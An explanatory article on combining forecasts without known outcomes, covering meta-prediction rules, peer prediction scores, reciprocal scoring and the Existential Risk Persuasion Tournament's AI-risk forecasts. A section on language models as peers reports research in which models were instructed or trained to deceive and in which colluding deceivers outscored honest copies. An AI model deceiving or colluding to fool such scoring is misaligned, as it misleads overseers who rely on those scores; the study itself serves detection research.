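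A separate line of work starts from the same pair of questions, which, according to *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), Palley and Soll introduced in 2019. It tries to correct simple averages for giving too much weight to what everyone already knows. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and a widely reported estimate is 60. Each forecaster averages the reported estimate with private evidence, and the private evidence averages 100 across forecasters. The forecasts then average 80, and adding forecasters doesn't remove the error because every forecast includes the reported estimate.

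Meta-predictions can reveal this error. Someone whose own forecast is 90 thinks that 90 is the best guess, so they expect other people's private evidence to average 90 and other people's forecasts to average 75, halfway between 60 and 90. They are 5 too low about the crowd and 10 too low about the truth. Someone who says 70 expects an average of 65, and is 15 too low about the crowd and 30 too low about the truth. If ω is the share of each forecast that rests on private evidence (here one half), then in a large crowd

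meta-prediction − actual average = ω × (forecast − truth).

The organiser knows everything on the left-hand side as soon as the forecasts are in. So in this model, people who predict the crowd well are also right about the world.

Palley and Soll's "minimal pivoting" moves the average forecast away from the average meta-prediction by the distance between them. In the example, the meta-predictions average 70, so the pooled forecast rises from 80 to 90, which removes half the error. Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, use the meta-predictions to weight the forecasts instead. In the same model, one forecaster might say 90 and expect an average of 75, while another says 130 and expects 95. Weights of 75% and 25% bring their combined meta-prediction to 80, the actual average forecast, and their combined forecast to 100, which is correct.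 Real answers are much noisier, and people differ in what they take to be common knowledge.

These weights use one question at a time. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom Based on Predicting Opinions of Others* (McCoy and Prelec, 2023) extends the surprisingly popular rule into a statistical model that can also estimate each person's expertise from several questions. That would give an organiser something like a track record before any outcome is known.

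### Choosing the side that predicts the crowd better

Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, wanted a rule that is simple enough to explain to the people who are supposed to trust it. It works as follows:

1. Ask each person for the probability that a statement is true, and for the average probability they think the others will give.
2. Average everyone's probabilities.
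3. Separate the people above 50% (the "true" side) from those below 50% (the "false" side), and average the meta-predictions on each side.
4. Adopt the answer of the side whose average meta-prediction is closer to the actual average. For a probability, average the forecasts on that side.

In their example, two of six people think a statement is false and four think it is true. The average forecast of all six is 60%. The "false" side predicts, on average, that this figure will be 55%, and the "true" side predicts 75%. The "false" side is closer, so the rule answers "false". It gives a probability of 25%, the average forecast of the two people on that side, who are weighted equally while the other four get no weight. A majority vote and the plain average would both answer "true". So would a rule that follows the more confident side. The four must average 77.5% for the overall average to be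 60%, so they are slightly more confident than the two.

The rule is similar to the surprisingly popular rule. In the example, it would answer "true" if the average forecast were above 65%, the midpoint between the two sides' meta-predictions. The surprisingly popular rule, applied to the same probabilities, would answer "true" if the average forecast were above 68%, the average of all six meta-predictions. The two rules would disagree only if the average forecast fell between 65% and 68%.

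Zhang and colleagues prove that in large groups their rule picks the right answer, even when the majority is wrong, as long as people who are right about the statement also tend to predict the group better. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because if the people with the right answer predict the group better, then the side that predicts better has the right answer. That step is not exact, since the rule compares each side's average guess, in which individual errors can cancel. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on how often the assumption holds. By one of their measures, it held for 45 of the 50 capitals statements and 397 of 500 statements about school science, and an organiser would not know which statements were the exceptions.

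The table compares the rules on both sets of statements. The Brier scores apply only to rules that produce a probability.

| Rule | Errors on 50 state capitals | Brier score | Errors on 500 science statements | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | – | 114 | – |
| Average probability | 23 | 0.207 | 126 | 0.171 |
| More confident side | 11 | 0.165 | 90 | 0.148 |
| Minimal pivoting | 5 | 0.138 | 103 | 0.147 |
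| Surprisingly popular | 7 | – | 81 | – |
| Palley and Satopää's weights | 3 | 0.087 | 98 | 0.138 |
| The same, adjusted for outliers | 15 | 0.160 | 113 | 0.149 |
| Side with better meta-predictions | 2 | 0.055 | 79 | 0.134 |

On the state capitals quiz, every rule that uses meta-predictions beats the majority. Zhang's rule also gets all 17 true statements right, so it isn't just biased towards "false". Adjusting for outliers makes Palley and Satopää's weights much worse, presumably because the few people who know the answer look like outliers. But all 50 statements test for the same mistake in the same 89 people, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about other subjects.

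The science statements are a better guide. Here Zhang's rule makes 31% fewer errors than the majority. It makes only two fewer errors than the surprisingly popular rule, a difference that could easily be chance, and eleven fewer than the confidence rule, which may also be chance. Its Brier score is 0.037 better than that of the plain average, a large gain by the standards of forecasting research, but only 0.004 better than that of Palley and Satopää's weights.

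### Confidence against meta-prediction accuracy

In the state capitals quiz, confidence was related to accuracy only for the 17 states where the largest city is the capital. For those states, ten extra percentage points of confidence went with a 7.6-point lower chance of being wrong. For the other 33, there was no relationship. Someone who has never heard of Springfield and thinks Chicago is the capital of Illinois can be as confident as someone who knows the right answer.

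Meta-predictions were informative in both groups of states. When a person's guess of the crowd's average was off by 10 more points, their answer was 10 points more likely to be wrong on the 17 states and 6 points more likely on the 33. These estimates compare each person's answers with one another, so they don't just reflect differences between good and bad students. A meta-prediction helps show which of a person's answers to trust, as did the confidence that pairs shared when looking at faint images.

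On the science statements, which were less often misleading, confidence predicted accuracy at every level of difficulty, but less strongly overall than meta-prediction did. A one-standard-deviation improvement in meta-prediction was associated with a 10-point lower chance of error, compared with 7 points for the same increase in confidence. The confidence rule made fewer errors than Zhang's rule at one of the five levels, the statements for ninth and tenth grade (27 versus 29).

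Both signals weakened as the statements got harder. On the easiest statements, ten points of error in predicting the crowd's answers went with an 8.5-point higher chance of being wrong, compared with 5 or 6 points at the two hardest levels. Zhang and his colleagues suggest that even people who know the answer to a hard question struggle to guess how many others know it. The weaker signals are a drawback for anyone who wants to use the rule where experts are scarce.

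### Which message readers believe

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people would take advice based on meta-prediction accuracy. About 800 participants stated a probability for each of the 50 capitals statements, read a message about what an earlier group had thought, and then stated a new probability. Each participant saw one type of message throughout:

- The majority of the earlier group answered true (or false).
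- The people who answered true (or false) were more confident than those who disagreed.
- The people who answered true (or false) were better at predicting the average of other people's estimates.
- A coin flip came up true (or false).

The coin was rigged so that its result always matched the answer in the message about meta-predictions. Comparing how people responded to the two would therefore show whether they thought the reason meant something.

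The message about meta-predictions helped most. The majority message improved people's probabilities by 7.3 percentage points less, the coin message by 3.1 less and the confidence message by 2.5 less. People moved about as far towards the answers of confident people as towards those of good predictors, so the advantage over the confidence message came mainly from advice that was right more often. They moved 4.7 points less towards the coin's answers, which suggests that they found the reason given for the meta-prediction advice informative. But the supposed coin flip still improved their probabilities more than an honest report of the majority's opinion, so people were apparently willing to follow a message with no reason behind it.

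A second experiment, with 1,001 people, makes this problem worse. Its messages gave probabilities instead of a plain true or false, and advice based on meta-predictions improved people's answers by an average of 12.7 points. The same probabilities improved answers almost exactly as much when they were attributed to a random number generator. The researchers think participants noticed that the numbers weren't random, but people may also drift towards any number they see. The experiments show that good advice improves answers, but they are weaker evidence that readers understand why it is good. Because the advice was right on 48 of the 50 statements, they also can't show whether readers would resist wrong advice.

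### Basketball and football games

Every result so far concerns facts that somebody already knows. In a large enough group, a few people know that the capital of Washington is Olympia, and the rules are good at finding them. In a forecasting tournament, nobody knows the outcome, though some may have better probabilities than others. Prelec and colleagues accept that their rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so they suggest asking, for example, whether a rise in temperature is more likely than not "given current evidence".

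Few tests have used real forecasts. Palley and Soll asked between 48 and 165 people to predict 120 games in the American college basketball tournaments of 2014 to 2016, and to guess the average probability that others would give. Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on these forecasts. Zhang's rule got 29 games wrong, the confidence rule 31 and the others 30, while picking the betting favourites would have got 27 wrong. Brier scores ranged from 0.176 for minimal pivoting to 0.188 for the plain average, with Zhang's rule at 0.186.

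Confidence was also the better signal here. A one-standard-deviation increase in confidence was associated with a 5-point lower chance of picking the wrong team, and a one-standard-deviation improvement in meta-prediction with a 3-point lower chance. The organisers of these tournaments rank the teams in advance, which probably helps people judge how sure to be. Martinie and colleagues found no significant difference between using their weights and taking a plain average on the same games, and suspect that the group contained no experts.

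Lee and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on all 256 regular-season NFL games in 2017–18. Each week they paid 100 online workers to pick winners, rate their confidence and guess how many others would agree with them. They applied the rule to the workers who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", 18 a week on average, because these workers were about as accurate as media experts. The rule did much worse when applied to all the workers. Self-rated expertise was useless in the geopolitical tournaments, but here it seems to have identified the better forecasters, perhaps because football fans find out every week whether their predictions were right. However, Lee and colleagues chose this group after looking at the results, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

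*Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* originally reported that the surprisingly popular rule got 174 games right and beat every alternative. Its corrigendum fixed a coding error and lowered the figure to 170, slightly below the 172.5 for a majority vote of the same workers (a tied vote counts as half a game) and just above the 169 for a confidence-weighted vote. The rule still did better than 69 of the 94 media experts, but so did the majority vote.

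The rule can go wrong when nobody has special knowledge. Before the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% of the workers picked Cleveland, and the average expectation was that 20% would. The rule therefore chose Cleveland, but Pittsburgh won. In a group of about 18 people, that two-point difference is less than one person's vote, yet the rule treats it the same as the 21-point surprise about Seattle.

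The most favourable result on real events comes from two studies that The Living Library's *Crowdsourcing the future* summarises. Combining people's forecasts with their predictions of other people's forecasts did significantly better than both the usual crowd average and earlier methods of this kind. But there was no gain for basketball and football, so an organiser should test a rule on questions like their own before giving anyone zero weight for predicting others' forecasts badly.

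## Scoring forecasters against one another before outcomes are known

Peer prediction, named by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser in 2005, is a family of methods that score a forecaster against other people's reports instead of against outcomes. It needs only the forecasts, whereas the rules tested on the state capitals quiz also need each person to guess what the others will say. Forecasters don't rate one another, but several people must have answered many of the same questions.

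These methods were mostly designed to pay people for honest answers that nobody could check. Wang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used them to find good forecasters. An organiser computes each person's peer assessment score from everyone's forecasts, without any outcomes, and the score should reflect the person's average accuracy. On each question, they gave equal weight to the best-scoring people who had answered it and no weight to anyone else. The number of people they kept was a tenth of all participants or ten, whichever was more.

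### Four forecasters and three questions

Suppose four people forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, whether a ceasefire will last the year and whether a minister will resign. The last column of the table shows their Brier scores if the bank cuts rates, the ceasefire fails and the minister resigns. The three columns before it can be calculated before the outcomes are known. Lower numbers are better in every column except "agreement beyond chance".

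| | Rate cut | Ceasefire | Resignation | Squared gap from others' average | Squared gap from pushed average | Agreement beyond chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.047 |
| Ben | 80% | 10% | 60% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| Cho | 70% | 30% | 80% | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.073 |
| Dev | 40% | 60% | 30% | 0.160 | 0.294 | 0.029 | 0.403 |

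The simplest stand-in for a missing outcome is the average of the other people's forecasts, which is 63% for Ana's forecast of the rate cut. The proxy score is based on the squared gap between a forecast and that average. It correctly ranks Dev last but puts the other three in the wrong order. Averages tend to be too close to 50%, so the score favours people who are also close to 50%. Jens Witkowski and colleagues, who proposed proxy scores in 2017, recommended first moving the average towards 0% or 100%. The adjustment that Dana and colleagues used changes 63% to 75% and puts all four people in the right order.

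Correlated agreement, a method by Victor Shnayder and colleagues, uses no stand-in. It measures how much more often two people vote the same way than they would by chance:

1. Treat each forecast as the chance that the person votes yes. Ana and Ben both vote yes with probability 0.72 on the rate cut (0.9 × 0.8), 0.02 on the ceasefire and 0.42 on the resignation, which averages 0.387.
2. Ana votes yes 60% of the time overall and Ben 50%, so if their votes were unrelated, both would vote yes 30% of the time.
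3. The difference, 0.087, is their agreement beyond chance. Do the same for Ana with Cho and Ana with Dev, ignore minus signs, and average the three.

Wang and colleagues add up this difference over all four combinations of yes and no, which multiplies every score by four. Ana and Ben tie even though Ana is more accurate, because each of Ben's forecasts is ten points lower than Ana's, and a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. Because the method ignores minus signs, it also gives someone who is reliably wrong as much credit as someone who is reliably right, so it works only if people do better than guessing.

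Averaging just Ana's and Ben's forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.056, while averaging all four gives 0.113.

### Correcting a stand-in that is often wrong

The surrogate score, which Liu and Chen (2018) introduced in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, replaces the missing outcome with a random one. For each question, the organiser draws a stand-in that is "yes" with a probability equal to the others' average forecast. The stand-in is often wrong, but an organiser who knows how often can correct for it. Let e₁ be the chance that the stand-in is "no" when the truth is yes, and e₀ the chance that it is "yes" when the truth is no. For a forecast p, the corrected Brier score is

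[(1 − e₀)(1 − p)² − e₁p²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the stand-in is "yes", and

[(1 − e₁)p² − e₀(1 − p)²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if it is "no".

Suppose e₀ is 20%, e₁ is 30% and the forecast is 90%. The corrected score is −0.47 if the stand-in is "yes" and 1.13 if it is "no". If the event happens, the stand-in is "yes" 70% of the time and the corrected score averages 0.01, the true Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, it averages 0.81, again the true score. Any single corrected score is far from the true one, so the method needs many questions.

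The organiser estimates the error rates from how often people agree. They draw three people's votes on each question and count how often a given vote is yes, how often a given pair are both yes, and how often all three are yes. With the error rates above and 40% of the questions resolving yes, these shares are 40%, 22% and 14.2%. If the votes were independent of one another, the shares would be 40%, 16% and 6.4%. The three shares are enough to solve for the two error rates and the proportion of questions that resolve yes.

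A mirror-image solution also fits the same shares. In it, 60% of the questions resolve yes, and the stand-in is wrong 80% of the time when the truth is yes and 70% of the time when it is no. The version that Wang and colleagues use keeps whichever solution has the votes leaning towards the truth. This assumes that the crowd leans that way, which the data can't confirm.

### Fourteen sets of human forecasts

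Wang and colleagues tested five peer assessment scores, which were the proxy score, the surrogate score, correlated agreement and two other correlation methods. Four of their 14 data sets came from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The other seven came from the MIT studies behind the surprisingly popular rule, with three on state capitals, two on art prices and one each on general knowledge and skin lesions. The seven tournament sets had between 87 and 3,086 people, and the MIT sets between 20 and 51. Majority votes were right on 86% to 96% of the yes-or-no questions in the tournaments, but on 58% to 76% in the MIT sets. The main analysis used each person's last forecast on a question and left out people with fewer than 15 forecasts.

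Peer scores tracked accuracy fairly well. On the 0-to-2 scale, individual Brier scores averaged about 0.30 for the 5% of forecasters with the best peer scores and about 0.45 for all forecasters. About half of the forecasters in the top 30% by peer score were the same under all five methods. Of these, 60% were also in the top 30% by accuracy, twice the share expected by chance.

The table groups the data sets and gives average Brier scores on the doubled scale. The log-odds pool in this study doubles the average log-odds, which pushes the result towards 0 or 1.

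| Data sets | Plain average, everyone | Plain average, top group by surrogate score | Plain average, top group by correlated agreement | Log-odds pool, everyone | Log-odds pool, top group by surrogate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4) | 0.161 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.068 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 0.180 | 0.158 | 0.174 | 0.144 | 0.146 |
| State capitals (3) | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.193 | 0.490 | 0.230 |
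| Other MIT sets (4) | 0.432 | 0.434 | 0.429 | 0.553 | 0.549 |
| All 14 | 0.290 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.317 | 0.257 |

Averaging only the top group lowered the overall Brier score by more than a fifth. It beat the plain average of everyone by a statistically significant margin on eight to ten of the 14 sets, depending on the method, and did significantly worse on one. The longer version of the study, *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), also gives average log scores, which fell from 0.453 to 0.388 with the surrogate score and to 0.369 with correlated agreement.

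The overall average overstates the method's benefit, however. About three fifths of the gain over the plain average comes from the three groups that took the capitals quiz, where a few people know the answer and most share one misconception. Most of the rest comes from the Good Judgment Project, where the plain average is a weak baseline because it is too close to 50%. The log-odds pool of everyone does slightly better there than the plain average of the top group. Adding selection to the log-odds pool lowers its score from 0.082 to 0.068, and this 17% reduction is a fairer estimate of what the peer scores contribute.

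Several sets showed little or no gain. In one group of paid workers from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, all five methods did worse than the plain average, by between 0.003 and 0.012. On general knowledge and skin lesions, the surrogate score improved on the plain average by less than 0.01. On one of the art-price sets, every method scored between 0.52 and 0.54, which was worse than the plain average (0.47) and worse than always saying 50% (0.50).

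Short records can't fully explain the poor results in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, although Wang and colleagues blame them, noting that its forecasters answered fewer than 40 questions each. People in the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project also averaged just under 40 answers, yet using the surrogate score there lowered the Brier score from 0.151 for the plain average to 0.063. The weak link between the Hybrid forecasters' early and late scores suggests that they may have differed less in lasting skill.

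Other methods that use no outcomes were less dependable. Variational inference, which estimates people's reliability and the answers together, was almost perfect on two of the capitals groups but scored 0.841 on general knowledge, far worse than always saying 50%. Minimal pivoting, which uses meta-predictions, averaged 0.423 on the seven MIT sets, slightly worse than the plain average's 0.410. The top group by surrogate score got 0.332.

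The best evidence that the scores detect lasting skill comes from questions with more than two possible answers. Wang and colleagues used peer scores from yes-or-no questions to choose forecasters for these questions. In three years of the Good Judgment Project, the group with the best surrogate scores had an average Brier score of 0.130, against 0.238 for the plain average, where lower is better. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the figures were 0.486 and 0.502.

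### When most forecasters share a mistake

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho read the same newsletter, and its author has misjudged all three situations. The bank doesn't cut rates, the ceasefire lasts and the minister stays. The forecasts haven't changed, so the peer scores haven't either, and Dev still comes last. But Dev is now the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.137, while the others score between 0.54 and 0.65. Averaging Ana's and Ben's forecasts now gives a Brier score of 0.623, compared with 0.447 for averaging all four.

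No formula can fix this using the forecasts alone, because they are identical in the two cases, so the organiser needs some outside information. Liu and Chen show that, in principle, it is enough to know whether yes or no is the more common outcome across all the questions. An organiser who knew that most of these three events would not happen could tell that the majority was wrong. This works only if the majority's errors follow a consistent pattern over many questions.

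The surrogate score can work even when the majority is often wrong, because it requires only that the error rates e₀ and e₁ add up to less than 100%, meaning that people say yes more often when the truth is yes than when it is no. In one of the capitals groups, Liu and Chen found error rates of 53% for one kind of statement (presumably the false ones) and 23% for the other. These add up to 76%, which leaves enough information for the method to work. The rates added up to 94% on general knowledge and 93% on the art-price set where selection backfired, so those answers contained almost no information about the truth. The method estimated these sums at only 66% and 82%, which made the answers look more informative than they were.

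Shared errors can distort peer scores even when every forecaster does better than guessing. Suppose ten people vote on questions that resolve yes half the time. Three of them always repeat the same newsletter, which is right 60% of the time. The other seven work independently and are each right 80% of the time. If each person's peer score is their average rate of agreement with the other nine, a newsletter reader scores 66%, agreeing with the other two readers every time and with each independent forecaster 56% of the time. An independent forecaster scores 64%, agreeing with each reader 56% of the time and with each other independent 68% of the time. So the three worst forecasters get the best peer scores. If six of the ten were readers, the scores would be 80% for readers and 60% for independents.

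All five methods assume that forecasters' errors are independent given the true outcome. Real forecasters break this assumption, and many in the Good Judgment Project discussed questions in teams. That may have done little damage because the elite teams, who were the most accurate, were probably among the groups that agreed most. In other crowds, people who agree may be copying each other, and in Cooke's inaccurate expert panels the accurate experts tended to disagree with the rest. Wang and colleagues warn against using their method when forecasters talk before answering or are computer models trained on similar data with similar methods.

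### Paying people for agreement

The study used old forecasts from people who didn't know anyone would compute peer scores from them. Once an organiser announces that money or influence depends on these scores, people have a reason to change their answers. Suppose Ana believes a rate cut is 90% likely but expects the others to average 63%. Under the simple proxy score, she does best by reporting 63%.

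According to Liu and Chen, honest reporting is a forecaster's best strategy in ordinary peer prediction only if everyone else is honest, and in experiments groups settled on dishonest patterns more often than on the honest one. Later designs ensure that no dishonest pattern scores higher than honesty, but at least one still scores the same. For instance, if everyone swaps yes and no, the same reports still match, so the scores don't change.

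Liu and Chen reply that the surrogate score removes the reward for empty agreement. If everybody always says yes, all three shares in the calculation are 100%. The estimated error rates are then 0% and 100%, and because these add up to exactly 100%, the organiser pays nobody. They prove that, with enough people and questions, honesty is each person's best policy whatever the others do, as long as everyone applies one reporting strategy to all their questions.

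Some such restriction is unavoidable. Suppose two people have seen opposite evidence, but everyone else's reports are the same for both. A formula that always rewards honesty would have to score "yes" higher for one of them and "no" higher for the other, which it cannot do using only the reports. The restriction also leaves room for collusion. If forecasters privately agree to say yes whenever a question mentions a number, their answers will match far more often than they would by chance, and the method will score them as if they were well informed.

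A rule that pays people fairly on average may be a poor way to rank them. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) treats the link between individual scores and actual quality as a goal in itself, and criticises Liu and colleagues for using it mainly to support their theory of incentives. Setting weights depends on that link. Organisers have nonetheless used surrogate scores for the incentives they create, as *Replication Markets* (2020) did for survey forecasts about scientific claims that nobody would ever check. Reciprocal scoring, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used, explicitly pays people to predict another group's answers.

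### Language models as peers

AI models usually evaluate each other through ratings. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each language model ranks anonymous answers from all the models, including its own, much as Burgman's scientists scored their colleagues. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction instead. A small scoring model estimates the probability of one model's written answer, first without seeing another model's answer to the same question and then after seeing it. The other model's score is the increase in log-probability. The idea is that someone who can solve a hard problem can often also guess where others will go wrong, so a good answer helps to predict bad ones more than bad ones help to predict it.

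Qiu and colleagues tested peer scoring on 37,079 questions with known answers, using open models from 2023 and 2024. Larger models got higher scores on average. Across subject areas, peer scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.50, but it ranged from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the highest correlation was 0.19, from a scoring model with half a billion parameters. A scoring model with 7 billion parameters gave −0.16, but asking the same model to grade the answers directly gave 0.24.

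Peer prediction is therefore most useful when no capable judge is available. Models asked to grade answers did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues also used peer prediction in training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer scores from a model with 135 million parameters, which restored most of the lost accuracy.

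They also ran a version of the newsletter problem with four copies of one model, instructing one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, the honest copies scored higher when there was one deceiver, but the deceivers scored higher when there were two or three. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scoring model, the honest copies still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and the results were mixed when there were three. Qiu and colleagues describe protection against collusion as an open problem.

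Shared errors may be harder to guard against in forecasts than in these written answers. Models that err independently will seldom make the same mistake in a long answer, because it can be wrong in many ways. But a forecast on a yes-or-no question can only be too high or too low, and models trained on much of the same text may well err in the same direction.

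## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Reciprocal scoring adapts peer prediction to questions whose answers nobody will know for decades, if ever. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, splits them into two teams that can't talk to each other, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for questions such as how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent, which no outcome can settle because nobody can observe the same country both with and without the mandate. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for forecasts of human extinction.

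### Why guessing at others might produce honest answers

Forecasters who must predict what careful people will say about a hard question, without asking them, have little to go on except their own careful work. This reasoning holds only if they all expect the others to do the work too. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all build serious models and arrive at 500 million. In each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so the prize by itself doesn't favour the best answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, only 500 million can win. The method therefore requires forecasters with strong reputations. It also assumes that everyone who does the work reaches the same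 answer, which is a strong assumption for questions about human extinction.

The paper has a more formal version. Each forecaster studies a question with true answer θ, forms a noisy impression θᵢ and submits a forecast f. They lose α(f − θ)² because they care about the truth, and π(f − f̄)² because of the prize, where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. Their best forecast is

f = [αE(θ) + πE(f̄)] / (α + π),

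a weighted average of what they expect the truth to be and what they expect others to say. If a forecaster has nothing but their own impression, θᵢ is the best guess at both, so honesty pays whatever the size of the prize. A bigger prize is just a reason to study harder.

Real forecasters also share public information, which the model leaves out. In the earlier example, where the right answer is 100 and everyone has read an estimate of 60, honest forecasts average 80. The published estimate is a better guide to what others will say than to the truth, so the prize moves forecasts towards it. If honest forecasters would give private evidence a weight of ω, and the prize's share of their motivation is r = π/(α + π), the weight falls to (1 − r)ω/(1 − rω). When ω and r are both one half, private evidence gets one third of the weight, and forecasts average about 73. Forecasters who cared only about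 the prize would all say 60.

Karger and colleagues discuss the related worry that people will ignore private information if they think the other team lacks it. They recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. To discourage laziness and collusion, they suggest keeping team membership anonymous and requiring visible contributions to discussion.

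### Two studies in the pandemic

The first study tested whether reciprocal scoring reduces accuracy on questions that do resolve. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. Karger and colleagues randomly divided them into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. In the control group, prizes went to people drawn at random.

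The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. More negative numbers are better.

| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

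For middle estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes. When people also had to say how uncertain they were, it produced about two thirds of the improvement over random prizes that outcome scoring did, a statistically significant shortfall (p = 0.03). That is a good result for a method that needs no outcomes, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the people trying to match them had a target tied to real outcomes. On a question about the year 2100, neither the panel nor the people trying to match it expect an outcome to correct them.

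The second study, in August 2020, was closer to the method's intended use. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Both teams could read the same published models, so they would have agreed to some extent even if the models were wrong.

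The death forecasts show that forecasters can agree and still be very wrong. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Later research supported some of the policy rankings, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50. It gave less support to the forecasters' ranking of the three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Of 19 people who answered a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

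### The tournament and its two medians

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) planned to attach a reciprocal question to every long-run question, so that forecasters would get feedback within days instead of decades. They called the resulting scores a silver standard and advised giving the scores credit only if they reduced noise or bias or predicted real outcomes.

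The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, identified by their scores in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war and other dangers. The 59 main questions break down into 172, apparently because many cover several dates. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups, making new forecasts each time. They could win prizes for persuasive written arguments as well as for accuracy. For dates after 2030, they gave their own forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts, and the reciprocal score was based on those predictions. Separating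 the two answers removes the pull towards published estimates, but it also means that the score doesn't reward participants for the accuracy of their own long-run forecasts.

The table shows the median forecasts for AI, which appear in a post by Rose Hadshar and the institute. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 survive.

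| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, so in relative terms the two groups disagree most about the near future. Across all causes, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The groups disagreed least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement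 is about how fragile the world is in general.

Months of debate hardly changed these numbers. Participants who commented on the institute's posts blamed the format, citing anonymous teammates, replies that took more than a week, and far too many questions. One recalled people putting a higher probability on an event by 2030 than on the same event by 2050. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought most of the useful discussion was over after a couple of weeks.

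Poor debate can't be the whole explanation, because a better debate produced the same result. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a follow-up study of 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. At the start, the concerned group put the chance of an AI disaster by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and came to understand each other's arguments well, but they barely converged. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and an organiser who has to set weights for a forecast about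 this century can't expect discussion to settle it.

### People who predicted the others well

The tournament's reciprocal scores are the first evidence on whose forecasts to trust. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and within both groups the people with better scores gave lower estimates of risk. The next table compares each group's median estimate with that of its best-scoring fifth.

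| | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best fifth of superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (30 and 29) | 12% | 3% |
| Best fifth of AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

The five experts who scored best on intersubjective accuracy gave a chance of extinction below the superforecasters' median. If intersubjective accuracy is a sign of good judgement, this is a strong reason to favour the lower estimates, although five experts is a small sample.

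Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Their own long-range forecasts were extreme, but their short-range ones were not. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect embarrassing feedback.

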